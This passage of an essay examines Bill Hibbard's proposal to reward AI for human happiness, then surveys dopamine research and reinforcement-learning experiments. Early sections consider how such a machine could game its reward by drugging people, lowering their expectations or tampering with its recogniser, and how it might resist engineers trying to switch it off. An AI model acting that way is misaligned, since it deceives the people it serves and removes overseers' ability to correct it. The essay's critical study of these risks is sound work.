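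His third reason was that happiness would link the machine's values to people's. Durant had remarked that happiness is a signal that someone has achieved a goal and is not a goal in itself. Hibbard replied that it can be both, because happiness signals to a person's brain that something good has happened, while the machine's brain has the goal of observing that signal. As people's values changed, the behaviour that earned the machine its reward would change too. Hibbard called this keeping humans "in the loop", and argued that a machine with people in its loop would have no motive to build a machine without them.

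A machine rewarded for human happiness can also change what makes people happy. Hibbard hoped that machines would discover that tolerant people are happier and would promote tolerance. A machine could just as well discover that people who expect little are happier, and teach people to expect little. Its reward would rise in both cases, although most people would welcome only the first. Keeping people in the loop protects them only if the machine doesn't have too much power over what makes them happy.

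### Machines with no interests of their own

Hibbard wanted machines to have no innate values in their own interest. In 2001 he reasoned that people would not understand the machines' thoughts well enough to sort out conflicts between human interests and the machines' interests. In 2003 he gave the example of HAL, who values its own life above the crew's lives in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

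Hibbard applied this idea even to affection. People usually want to be with those they love, but a machine that wanted human company might force itself on someone who wanted to be alone. Hibbard suggested rewarding the machine when people want its company, so that it would try to be attractive without intruding. But a machine could also earn this reward by making people dependent on it.

Even a machine rewarded for human happiness would inevitably develop some self-interest. It can't make anyone happy if it breaks down, so it would learn to look after itself. Hibbard considered this safe because the machine would value itself only as a means to human happiness. If it predicted that people would be happier with a newer machine in its place, it would have no reason to keep itself running.

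But a subordinate value can still be strong. Suppose the machine predicts that its work will make a billion people happier for decades, and a few engineers want to switch it off. Resisting would annoy the engineers, but the predicted benefit to everyone else is far larger, so the machine would defend itself entirely for the sake of human happiness. Some people might accept that if the machine is right about the benefit. But if its prediction is wrong, or it has misunderstood happiness, the engineers may be trying to correct that mistake. The safety of derived self-interest therefore depends on how good the machine's reward and its model of the world are.

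### The baby and its mother

In an email of 11 May 2003, Hibbard argued that a machine could learn to care about people from something as crude as a recogniser of smiles and cheerful voices, because babies start with something equally crude. He said they love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby learns, it connects these with a rich set of values about its mother, through its model of her and their surroundings.

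By the learning rule described earlier, the child would learn to expect milk when it sees its mother's face, and to expect her face when it hears her footsteps. Once it has a model of her as a person who can be tired, pleased or ill, it can also predict how her condition will affect what happens next, and it comes to want her to be well.

Hibbard expected a machine to develop in the same way, from simple measures of human happiness to a detailed understanding of what makes people happy over a lifetime. On 30 May 2003 he listed what such a machine would associate with happiness, including a loving family life, adequate food and shelter, freedom, a meaningful vocation and friends. He also gave an example from his own marriage, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing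 her with a doll and a tape recording.

Durant had asked why this elaboration would happen, and how anyone could know that it would happen in the right way. Hibbard replied that elaborating values is the same as forming subgoals, and that calling some reasons "right" is already a value judgement, which has to come from the machine's base values. The first part of his reply explains why a machine would form further goals. The second part leaves Durant's second question open, since people outside the machine also have values and can ask whether they will like the result.

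The example also challenges the claim that derived values stay subordinate to innate ones. Adults still love their mothers decades after weaning. If that love were only a learned prediction of milk and warmth, it should have faded when those rewards stopped. One explanation is that other innate values, such as a liking for familiar voices and company, still support it. In that case the baby started with more than Hibbard's short list, and a machine might need more too. The other explanation is that the love has become independent of the rewards that produced it. That independence is what makes it love, but a machine whose values became independent in the same way would have motives its designer did not choose.

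### Weighing the present against later years

Hibbard's main answer to the worry that machines would drug people to make them happy was that drugs bring happiness only briefly. In 2005 he relied on the machine's simulation model to predict the unhappiness that would follow, and on its discount rate to give that unhappiness enough weight.

He gave no numbers, but the effect of the discount rate is easy to calculate. Suppose act A gives a person +10 units of happiness now and −2 a year for the next 20 years, as an addictive drug might. Act B gives nothing now and +1 a year for 20 years. If γ is the discount factor per year, the scores are

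A = 10 − 2·(γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰)

B = γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰

| γ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 8 | about 1 |
| 0.9 | about −6 | about 8 |
| 0.95 | about −14 | about 12 |

The machine supplies the drug at γ = 0.5 but not at 0.95, with the change at about 0.77. In every row, the reward is human happiness and the machine understands the consequences equally well, so the discount rate alone determines whether it helps or harms the person.

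Even at γ = 0.9, a machine that failed to predict the 20 bad years would score A at 10 and B at about 8, so it would supply the drug. A drug that kept people blissful for life without side effects would score well at any discount rate. To reject it, Hibbard would have had to argue that such bliss isn't the happiness he meant. His later preference for life satisfaction is a partial answer.

### What Hibbard required besides the reward

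Hibbard thought that machines needed the right discount rate and good teachers as well as the right reward. He wrote in 2002 that people would have to teach the first intelligent machines most of what they knew, including how to balance one person's interests against another's, so the teachers had to be sane and well disposed towards others. In 2003 he wanted the teachers to be publicly monitored, and screened like people who control major weapons. He also agreed that young machines should have limited access to senses and actions. These precautions make sense only if bad teaching can spoil a machine with a good reward, so Hibbard was in effect conceding that a machine's motives depend on its experience as well as its reward.

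The designer also has to combine the happiness of many people. Hibbard warned from the start against using the average. If nine people have a happiness of +5 and one has −5, the average is 4. If the unhappy person dies, the average of the remaining nine is 5, and the machine gets more reward. In 2001 he proposed a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and helps the ones who need it most. From 2004 he suggested still counting people after they die, at the lowest happiness value on the scale. If that value is −10, the death lowers the average from 4 to 3.5, so the machine gets more reward by preventing it.

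In 2005 Hibbard also drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people ignorant of their own place in society would want to make the worst off as well off as possible. Hibbard proposed that machines should maximise the happiness of the least happy person. Taken literally, this conflicts with his rule about the dead. Once anyone has died, the least happy person is a dead one, and nothing the machine does for the living can raise the minimum. Hibbard saw a similar problem with people whom nothing could console, and said only that designers should avoid it. His 2004 and 2008 proposal to give unhappiness more weight than happiness works better, because the dead then add a constant amount and the machine can still do some good for the living.

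Hibbard regarded such details as political questions, and he saw the main danger in politics. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He expected corporations and governments to choose the rewards of the most powerful machines, and to choose profit or military power unless a public movement forced them not to. If the reward determines a machine's motives, it matters a great deal who sets it. When Yudkowsky asked for one enforceable regulation, Hibbard drafted a rule on 29 May 2003 requiring every sufficiently powerful learning machine to have human happiness as its "only initial reinforcement value". He guessed that the threshold might be 10¹⁵ operations per second.

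So Hibbard was proposing a law after all, with courts to settle disputes. His objections to Asimov's laws apply less to this one, because it would bind the people who build machines, and human judges can understand other people. But judges would also have to know whether a machine had the required reward, and Hibbard admitted that enforcement was a hard problem. In 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

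### Four assumptions

Even with a long view, good teachers, a fair way of combining people's happiness and a cooperative government, we can infer safe motives from chosen rewards only if four other things are also true.

1. The machine comes to pursue what the reward tracks. Suppose that during its training a medical machine gets its reward when patients are happy, and that patients are happy whenever it gives them good news. It could learn to make patients well, or it could learn to give good news. Both earn the same reward until the machine meets a patient who is seriously ill.

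2. Simple values keep their meaning as the machine elaborates them. A reward for smiles has to grow into concern for the people who smile, as the baby's liking for milk and warmth grows into love. Hibbard expected any truly intelligent machine to develop this way. But a better model of the world tells the machine more about what causes smiles, and it isn't obvious that this alone will make the machine care about anything beyond them.

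3. The machine can't get the reward by a route that nobody wants. It might change people so that they are easier to please, or interfere with the program that recognises happiness. Yudkowsky objected that it might fill the world with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard's claim that a well-motivated machine has no wish to find loopholes holds only if the reward itself has none.

4. Designers can specify the reward. They need a program that recognises people and their happiness and goes on doing so as people change, and they need an acceptable formula for combining the results. In 2002 Hibbard thought that recognising happiness "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines. He was still optimistic ten years later in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), where he called Muehlhauser's doubts about machines learning human values "overly pessimistic", although within a few months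 he published a note on an error in his 2001 column.

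## What brain science supports

Hibbard's case for choosing a machine's reward began with the claim that animal brains learn behaviour by reinforcement, with emotions supplying the rewards. Experiments since 2002 have strengthened the claim that brains learn by reinforcement, but they have also changed how researchers think this learning works. Whether emotions supply the rewards depends on what an emotion is, and researchers still disagree about that.

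### The circuit Hibbard relied on

In his papers of 2002 and 2004, Hibbard based the first half largely on a 1999 article by Joshua Brown, Daniel Bullock and Stephen Grossberg. They built a computer model of certain midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical that can strengthen connections between other nerve cells. They wanted to explain a pattern in recordings from monkeys. When a monkey unexpectedly gets apple juice, its dopamine cells fire a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a cue, such as a light, always comes a fixed time before the juice, the cells fire at the light and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice then doesn't arrive, their firing drops at the moment it was due.

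To behave like this, the cells need information about whether and when juice is coming. *Neural Dynamics of the Basal Ganglia during Perceptual, Cognitive, and Motor Learning* (Grossberg, 2016) describes how the model supplies these two kinds of information through separate pathways.

An excitatory pathway makes the dopamine cells fire in response to the light. At first only the juice excites them, through a relay in the brainstem. The juice also triggers a training signal to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives input from the cortex. This signal strengthens the connections from cortical cells that are active when the juice arrives, including cells that have kept firing since the light came on. After enough pairings, the light alone activates the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum then silences a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the relay, and the relay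 makes the dopamine cells fire.

An inhibitory pathway through patches of the striatum called striosomes cancels the response to the juice. The light starts a slow chemical process in the striosomal cells, which peaks after a different delay in each cell. The model has 40 delays, spread over about two seconds. When the juice sets off a dopamine burst, the burst strengthens the inhibitory output of the cells that are peaking at that moment. After training, those cells inhibit the dopamine cells just when the juice is due. The shortest delay is a tenth of a second, because faster inhibition would also cancel the response to the light.

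| After training | Excitation | Timed inhibition | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice on time | At the light and the juice | When juice is due | Burst at the light only |
| No juice | At the light | When juice is due | Burst at the light, then a dip |
| Juice late | At the light and the juice | When juice is due | Burst at the light, a dip, a burst at the juice |
| Juice early | At the light and the juice | None, because the early juice ends the memory of the light | Bursts at the light and the juice |

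Hibbard presented this circuit in his 2002 poster as the brain's version of Sutton's update rule. Its output resembles the reward prediction error, but the circuit learns differently. Under Sutton's rule, a prediction moves one step earlier with each trial. In the circuit, the light gains its effect directly, because cortical cells keep its signal active until the juice arrives.

Both pathways therefore need a short delay between the light and the juice. The excitatory pathway fails if the cortex no longer holds a signal of the light when the juice comes, and the inhibitory pathway has no timing signals beyond two seconds. These signals are about 50 milliseconds apart, so covering an hour with the same precision would take 72,000 of them. The delay also has to be regular. If the juice can come at any time within the two seconds, each timing signal coincides with it in only about one trial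 in forty, and none becomes strong enough to cancel the dopamine cells' response to the juice. In recordings with irregular delays, the cells did keep responding.

Hibbard's simulator had to fill this gap. He found some encouragement in Roland Suri, a modeller who had proposed that the brain runs through events in an internal model faster than they would actually happen. Suri cited indirect evidence that dopamine takes part in learning from such a model. If so, the brain could learn about distant rewards through a mechanism that covers only seconds.

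But brains have other ways of dealing with long delays. Bownds's *Emotional Mind*, a chapter of a textbook that Hibbard cited, describes learning that needs only one pairing and tolerates a long delay. Rats learn to avoid a taste if nausea follows it, but they do not learn to link nausea with bright light and noise. They learn to link pain with the light and noise, but not with the taste. A rat that became nauseous after eating the unfamiliar berries of the earlier example would learn to avoid them without having to review the day's events. An evolved inductive bias solves this one case of temporal credit assignment.

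A chess player could not use such a bias to find the move that lost the game, so Hibbard's argument for a simulator still holds for problems that evolved biases could not cover. It is weaker as an explanation of why consciousness evolved, because long delays alone did not require it. Grossberg also names working memory as a way to bridge delays. Like Hibbard, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2020) ties consciousness to credit assignment in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, but through thoughts about other thoughts rather than simulated experience.

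### From recordings to causes

The recordings that Brown, Bullock and Grossberg set out to explain were already famous. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) had used Wolfram Schultz's measurements from monkeys and the theory of temporal-difference learning to argue that dopamine cells signal errors in the prediction of future rewards. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells in those experiments fitted the pattern, which is a striking but incomplete match with the theory.

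Other researchers have since found the pattern in several species and with several ways of measuring dopamine. For humans, Hibbard cited a 2004 brain-imaging experiment by Ben Seymour and colleagues. Volunteers saw cues that predicted other cues, which predicted pain. Activity in the ventral striatum and in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, closely followed the prediction errors calculated by a temporal-difference model. This extended the evidence from juice to pain, and from single cues to sequences. But brain imaging measures changes in blood flow, so the experiment could not show which cells or chemicals carried the signal.

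Electrical recordings from the scalp also support this, with a similar reservation. The human brain produces a characteristic wave about a quarter of a second after bad news, such as a lost reward. *Modeling dopaminergic and other processes involved in learning from reward prediction error* (Pickering and Pesola, 2014) cites a review that found 32 studies in which the wave reflected the size of the prediction error and seven that contradicted this. Dopamine acts too slowly to produce the wave, but dopamine cells may also release a faster chemical that could.

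All these findings are correlations, so a signal that resembles a prediction error might accompany learning without causing it. Researchers had known since 1954 that electrical stimulation of some brain areas reinforces behaviour, and they later found that blocking dopamine weakens the effect. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a review of dopamine's functions, notes that these early methods could not target particular cells. The experiments did show that an animal will work for a signal inside its own brain, without food or water. Addictive drugs also release dopamine. The brain's reward systems evolved to promote survival, but both drugs and electrical stimulation can activate them without helping the animal survive.

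The decisive experiments used light to switch dopamine cells on and off. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues combined this technique with an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin had discovered in rats. If a rat has fully learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the tone together with a cue light before the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the cue light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. Steinberg's team let rats learn about one cue and then added another, but activated the dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived. These rats did learn about the added cue, because the artificial burst of dopamine activity replaced the missing error.

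Dudhabhate and Costa note that switching dopamine cells off has the opposite effect, imitating a disappointment. In monkeys, researchers followed one picture with juice and another with juice plus stimulation of the dopamine cells. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, the monkeys came to prefer the picture with the added stimulation within 20 to 25 repetitions. These experiments establish that brains use errors about reward to learn, which is what Hibbard most needed from brain science, but not that brains use Sutton's rule or learn everything this way.

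### A less tidy signal

In the simplest versions of the theory, the modeler chooses the step size α, or learning rate, in Sutton's rule. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the learning rate in mice depends systematically on the time between rewards.

Researchers played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while another waited 600 seconds and had six. The researchers judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick at the tone, before the sugar water came. This took an average of 94 trials with the short wait and 8.8 with the long one. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the short wait and 3.6 with the long one. Both groups took about the same total time to learn,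 so removing nine out of ten trials did not slow the mice down. A comparison of 30-second and 300-second waits gave the same ratio. In training with electric shocks, mice needed a third as many shocks to learn when the time between them was three times as long.

Burke and colleagues explain the law with a model in which learning begins at the reward and works backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain in effect checks whether some cue tends to come before it, and a rare reward causes a larger change than a frequent one. This is closer to Hibbard's picture of a person who feels ill and thinks back to the berries than to a prediction moving back step by step through earlier events. But in these experiments the tone came only about a second before the reward, so they don't show how animals learn over the long delays that interested Hibbard.

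Rewards that an animal fully expects are another complication, because once a prediction is accurate, the error should be zero all the way to the goal. But in 2013 researchers found that dopamine in part of the ventral striatum climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it knows is there. Some took this as a sign that dopamine also carries motivation. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a way to keep the older theory: if each step near the goal raises the predicted value by more than the last, as in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, the error climbs too. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right.

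Dopamine cells that project to different brain regions also have different genetic profiles, and many do not signal reward errors at all. The theory most clearly matches cells that connect the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, to the ventral striatum. Brown, Bullock and Grossberg had modelled cells in a neighbouring area, the substantia nigra. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine mostly follows the simple theory in tasks that a simple learner could solve, and that the discrepancies appear when animals do something more complicated.

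These revisions fit Hibbard's later model, which has a separate reward for each process, better than his earlier one. But they make brains a less helpful precedent for his proposal, because giving a machine one overall reward for human happiness does not copy the arrangement found in animals.

### Learning without reward

Psychologists found learning without reward decades before anyone recorded from a dopamine cell. Edward Tolman showed that rats that had explored a maze with no food in it could later use what they had learned when food appeared there. This is called latent learning because it does not show in the animal's behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

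Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while rats learned in this way. The experiment had three stages:

1. The rats met four neutral cues in pairs. Cue A always came before B, and C before D, with no food.
2. B now led to food and D led to nothing.
3. The researchers presented the cues again to see which of them sent the rats to the food port.

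In the final stage, rats with normal brain function went to the port more during A than during C. Neither cue had ever come before food, so the rats must have combined what they had learned about A leading to B with what they had learned about B leading to food. In other rats, the researchers switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes. These rats still responded to B, whose value they had learned from reward, but they no longer treated A and C differently because they could not infer a value for A.

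The dopamine measurements from the first stage are harder to reconcile with a pure reward signal. Each new cue produced a peak of dopamine that shrank with repetition, but the peaks shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding cue. When the researchers reversed the order in another group of rats, so that no earlier cue predicted B and D, the dopamine response to those cues returned at once. In these rats, dopamine reflected errors in predicting events unrelated to reward.

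*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In three experiments, researchers activated dopamine cells while rats were learning about cues. The rats learned what each cue led to, whether food or just another cue, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. The rats in Steinberg's experiment may likewise have learned that the added cue leads to food, which is different from valuing the cue itself.

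Hibbard partly anticipated this in 2004 with his idea of rewarding accurate prediction, since one chemical now seems to help brains learn both their model of the world and their behaviour. But correcting a prediction is a different kind of learning from seeking a reward. A learner can judge from a reward how well it did, but it still has to find out what would have been better. When a rat expects D and gets B, the event shows what the prediction should have been, so the rat does not need to try other predictions to see which one is rewarded. A brain can therefore learn a great deal about the world without reinforcement in the sense that matters for Hibbard's argument.

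His narrower claim, that minds learn *behaviours* by reinforcement, fits this evidence better. The rats' knowledge about A and B did not affect their behaviour until food gave them a use for it. But their later interest in A depended on something they had learned without reward. Rats that had learned different pairs would have wanted different things after the same rewards, so controlling an animal's rewards gives only partial control over what it comes to pursue.

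O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) object more broadly in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that dopamine theories mostly treat an animal as a passive recipient of rewards and punishments, whose behaviour sums up its past reinforcement, and so neglect the role of goals. Hibbard's model is less open to this objection than most, because his learner plans and imagines. But nothing in his lists of components explains how a mind commits to one goal and puts others aside. A person training for a marathon gets up to run in the rain, even though almost every immediate reward favours staying in bed. Discounting future rewards only slightly might explain why the plan is attractive, but not why the person keeps to it after the attraction has faded.

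### Whether emotions are rewards

Hibbard defined emotions as the values that reinforce behaviour, so no experiment could show that they are anything else. Evidence can still show whether the states people ordinarily call emotions work like built-in rewards. If they do, human feelings such as a mother's love are a good guide to what a designer could build into a machine.

Gerald Edelman, one of the two scientists from whom Hibbard took the usage, held that experience selects among the brain's circuits, strengthening some at the expense of others. Groups of cells he called value systems, including the cells that release dopamine, influence this selection by sending signals through much of the brain when something important happens. Edelman's group built a simulated creature, Darwin III, with an innate preference for light at the centre of its vision, and it learned to follow moving objects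 with its eye. That preference is very close to Hibbard's idea of an innate value. But few people would call it an emotion, and a brain could have value systems of this kind even if neither fear nor grief were one of them.

Rolls comes closer to identifying the two. In his theory, emotions are the states that rewards and punishments produce, and the type of event determines the emotion: getting a reward brings pleasure, missing one brings frustration or anger, the threat of punishment brings fear, and the end of punishment brings relief. Rolls argues that genes specify which things are rewarding and the animal learns how to get them, so the genes don't have to specify behaviour in detail. Hibbard's argument has the same structure, except that a designer specifies the rewards instead of genes.

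Even so, in Rolls's theory an emotion is a response to a reward. Besides reinforcing, it drives what the animal does next and can inform others, as when a monkey shows it is ready to fight by making an open-mouthed threat. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, also lists emotions among the effects of rewards, alongside learning, approach and choice, but adds that emotions are hard to investigate in animals. Most of the dopamine evidence comes from rats, mice and monkeys, so it supports Hibbard on learning but provides little evidence about feelings.

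Evidence from people with brain damage supports another part of Hibbard's view, which Crick and Edelman share, that intelligence depends on emotion. Bownds reports that too little emotion can disrupt rational behaviour as badly as too much. The evidence does not show whether people without normal feelings fail to learn from bad decisions, as Hibbard's model implies, or whether they might instead lack a feeling that favours one option when they choose.

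Appraisal theories, developed by the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus, explain emotions by a person's judgement of what an event means. Suppose someone steps on a passenger's foot in a crowded train. The pain is the same whether or not it was an accident, but the passenger is much more likely to get angry if it looks deliberate. The pain is a built-in punishment, while the anger depends on a belief about another person's intentions, which a newborn does not have.

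The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further, arguing that the brain starts with simple feelings that vary in pleasantness and intensity, and makes emotions out of them using concepts learned from other people. A racing heart becomes fear in a dark street and excitement at the start of a race. On this view, guilt, gratitude and shame, which Hibbard regarded as products of evolution, owe much of their content to culture.

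Researchers have not settled the matter. Bownds lists disagreements about how many basic emotions there are, whether they are separate states or points on a scale, and what would count as a clear test that one has occurred. The answer affects how much a designer would have to supply under Hibbard's proposal. If Rolls is right, a designer could replace evolution's list of rewards with a better one. If Barrett is right, human concern for others grows from a few crude feelings and a long upbringing among people who already have the concept, so choosing the reward would be a small part of the work. Barrett's theory therefore supports Hibbard's insistence on sane and kindly teachers better than Hibbard's own theory does.

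### A brain steered by innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed a model of the brain that closely resembles Hibbard's but is much more specific about anatomy. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, most of the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. In Byrnes's account, it has learning algorithms at birth but must acquire all its knowledge and skills. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits come from evolution and produce hunger, pain and other drives, as well as the reward signal.

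Learned predictors connect the two. Each predictor forecasts something the steering subsystem is about to do, such as releasing the stress hormone cortisol or preparing the body to eat, and updates when the forecast is wrong. One of them forecasts reward, which is the role of expected return in Sutton's theory. When a hungry person thinks of going to a restaurant, a predictor forecasts eating, and the steering subsystem responds with a reward while the person is still thinking. This makes the restaurant attractive, even though the innate circuits contain no concept of a restaurant.

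Hibbard said that a mind elaborates simple values through its model of the world, and Byrnes offers a mechanism for this. The mechanism does not require consciousness to solve the credit assignment problem. In his account, reward also depends partly on learned forecasts, so two people with identical innate circuits could find different thoughts rewarding. Byrnes agrees with Hibbard that a machine built this way would get its drives from its programmers, who could leave out hunger or jealousy and put in something else.

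Drives towards other people are harder to explain. The tongue detects sugar and nerves in the skin detect injury, so evolution could attach rewards directly to those signals. No sense organ detects that a friend is disappointed. A person infers it using concepts stored in the cortex, and because each brain learns these concepts for itself, genes cannot specify in advance which cells will represent a friend's disappointment.

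Byrnes has sketched a possible solution. Innate circuits might respond to faces, voices and other simple signs that someone is present, and predictors would then learn to recognise when a person is only thinking about someone. Imagining another person's feelings makes us feel a faint version of them. If the steering subsystem could distinguish this faint version from the person's own pleasure or pain, it could reward the thought of a friend's happiness and punish the thought of a friend's suffering. It might do the reverse for a rival. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has traced the whole circuit in a human brain.

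Byrnes's account suggests that Hibbard's explanation of how babies come to love their mothers is incomplete. Like Hibbard, Byrnes starts from simple signals, but he adds innate machinery that makes another person's feelings matter for their own sake. Without it, a child could learn exactly what makes its mother smile and care only about the smile. Byrnes expects that a machine with a powerful learning subsystem but no working social drives would treat people much as a ruthless psychopath would, however well it understood them. A program that recognises smiles would give such a machine a reason to study people, but a designer who wanted it to care about them would first have to find out how human brains produce that care.

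## Whether reinforcement is how machines become intelligent

Machines allow a more direct test of Hibbard's premise than brains do, because engineers know what they built in and can measure what the machine learned. By 2002, reinforcement had produced a backgammon program that played about as well as the best people. It had also been used in a simulated world where evolution chose the agents' values and the agents learned much of their behavior. Today's leading systems also learn by reinforcement, but only after learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing.

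### Backgammon and an artificial world

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes a neural network, a web of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, change as it learns. Given a backgammon position, the network estimates each side's chances of a normal or a double-value win. To choose a move, it scores the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best score. It learned by playing both sides itself. Because its weights started out random, its first games were random too and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. The only reward came at the end of each game.

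The program used a version of Sutton's rule that passes each error back further than one step. If Y_t is the network's estimate at move t and w its weights, the change after each move is

Δw = α·(Y_{t+1} − Y_t)·Σ λ^(t−k)·∇Y_k, summed over all moves k up to t

The first bracket is the prediction error, which includes no reward until the game ends. The term ∇Y_k gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k, and λ (lambda) sets how much of the error reaches earlier moves. At λ = 0, only the latest estimate changes. In the earlier example of an animal that waits ten moments for food, the prediction at the cue stays at 0 for ten trials with λ = 0, but rises by about 0.014 on the first trial with λ = 0.7.

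A network that had played 200,000 games, with only the positions of the pieces as input, matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Neurogammon also used hand-designed features, such as measures of how well a player was blocking the opponent. When Tesauro gave these features to the self-taught network, it surpassed every earlier program. In 1991 it lost to leading players by 13 points over 51 games, and a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The program also changed how experts play. For 30 years they had played certain opening rolls by exposing a piece to gain a strong position, but they largely gave this up after the program's analysis favoured another move.

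This result supports Hibbard's view that learning from rewards can find behaviour that nobody could have written down. But Tesauro also explained why backgammon was a favourable case. The dice exposed the program to varied positions and ensured that even games played at random ended. The program first learned simple ideas, such as that exposed pieces are bad, and these alone made it better than a typical beginner. It could also use the rules to work out exactly which positions it could move to, so it did not need to learn a simulation model. And because Tesauro wanted the program to win and rewarded it for winning, the experiment could not test what happens when a reward only approximates the designer's aim.

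David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 simulation was closer to Hibbard's theory as a whole, because it included the origin of values. Their report gave few of the settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent inherits this network and cannot change it. The action network chooses moves. Its initial weights are inherited, but it learns during the agent's life. The reward is the change in the evaluation from one moment to the next.

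An agent born liking nearby plants gets a reward whenever it approaches one. The programmers never tell it that food is good. Agents born liking carnivores tend to die before they reproduce, so selection favours more useful values. In Ackley and Littman's runs, populations with both evolution and learning lasted much longer than the others.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent and tried replacing the networks with short lists of adjustable rules. The table shows the average number of steps before a population died out, with each trial stopped at 2,000 steps.

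| Agents | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that both evolved and learned did best in both columns. But adding evolution to learning gained the neural agents only about 60 steps, while replacing their networks with rules gained about 200. Rule-based agents that learned without evolving even outlived neural agents that did both. So the form of the learner, which is part of its inductive bias, mattered more here than the evolved values. However, these short trials gave evolution little time to work, whereas Ackley and Littman's longest observations covered more than three million steps.

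They reported that, over such long periods, behaviour the agents had once learned, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. Good innate behaviour could then shield bad values from selection, because an agent that approaches plants from birth survives even if its evaluation network is poor. The bad values would matter again if the world changed and the agents had to learn something new. A designer who judges a machine's values by its good behaviour could miss the same kind of fault.

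### Baum's two gifts from evolution

In 2004 Hibbard found a fuller argument for his premise in Eric Baum's *What is Thought?*, where he also got the idea of prior biases. Baum wrote that evolution leads to creatures that are "essentially reinforcement learners with an innate, programmed-in reward system". His examples include avoiding pain, eating when hungry, wanting a parent's approval, and trying to stop whatever makes one's child cry.

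Inherited biases matter as well as rewards. Hibbard pointed out that reinforcement learning let people who had evolved in the tropics find food and warmth in the Arctic. Evolution in the tropics could not have given them the skill to make fur coats, but it did give them a liking for warmth and minds that readily connect an animal's fur with the animal's warmth. With only the liking for warmth, they would have frozen long before they learned to make coats by trial and error.

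In 2006 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that Baum's thesis was really Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Hibbard replied that Baum had used the razor to choose between kinds of reinforcement learning, and had given one chapter to reinforcement learning and another to experiments on credit assignment. Baum's book contains both ideas, but if intelligence comes largely from good biases, choosing the reward is a smaller part of building a mind than Hibbard's argument suggests. Evolution also tested its rewards and biases together, so a designer who gave a brain-like machine a new reward would be trying an untested combination.

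### When the best reward is not the aim

Hibbard assumed that a designer who wants people to be happy should reward the machine for their happiness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) questioned this kind of assumption by separating fitness, the experimenter's measure of success, from reward, the signal the learner is trained on. They defined the best reward as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across the environments it might encounter.

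In their first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at every step. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent over lives of 75,000 steps.

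| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward penalises a hungry agent for being thirsty as well, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Agents with this reward did far better than agents whose reward depended only on hunger. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

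In principle, an agent rewarded only for food could learn to value water, as the animal in the earlier example learned to value the cue. The learning method in these experiments would eventually find the best behaviour under any of the rewards. But the agent has a limited life, and a built-in dislike of thirst means it doesn't have to discover the connection. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can help limited agents serve their designer's goals.

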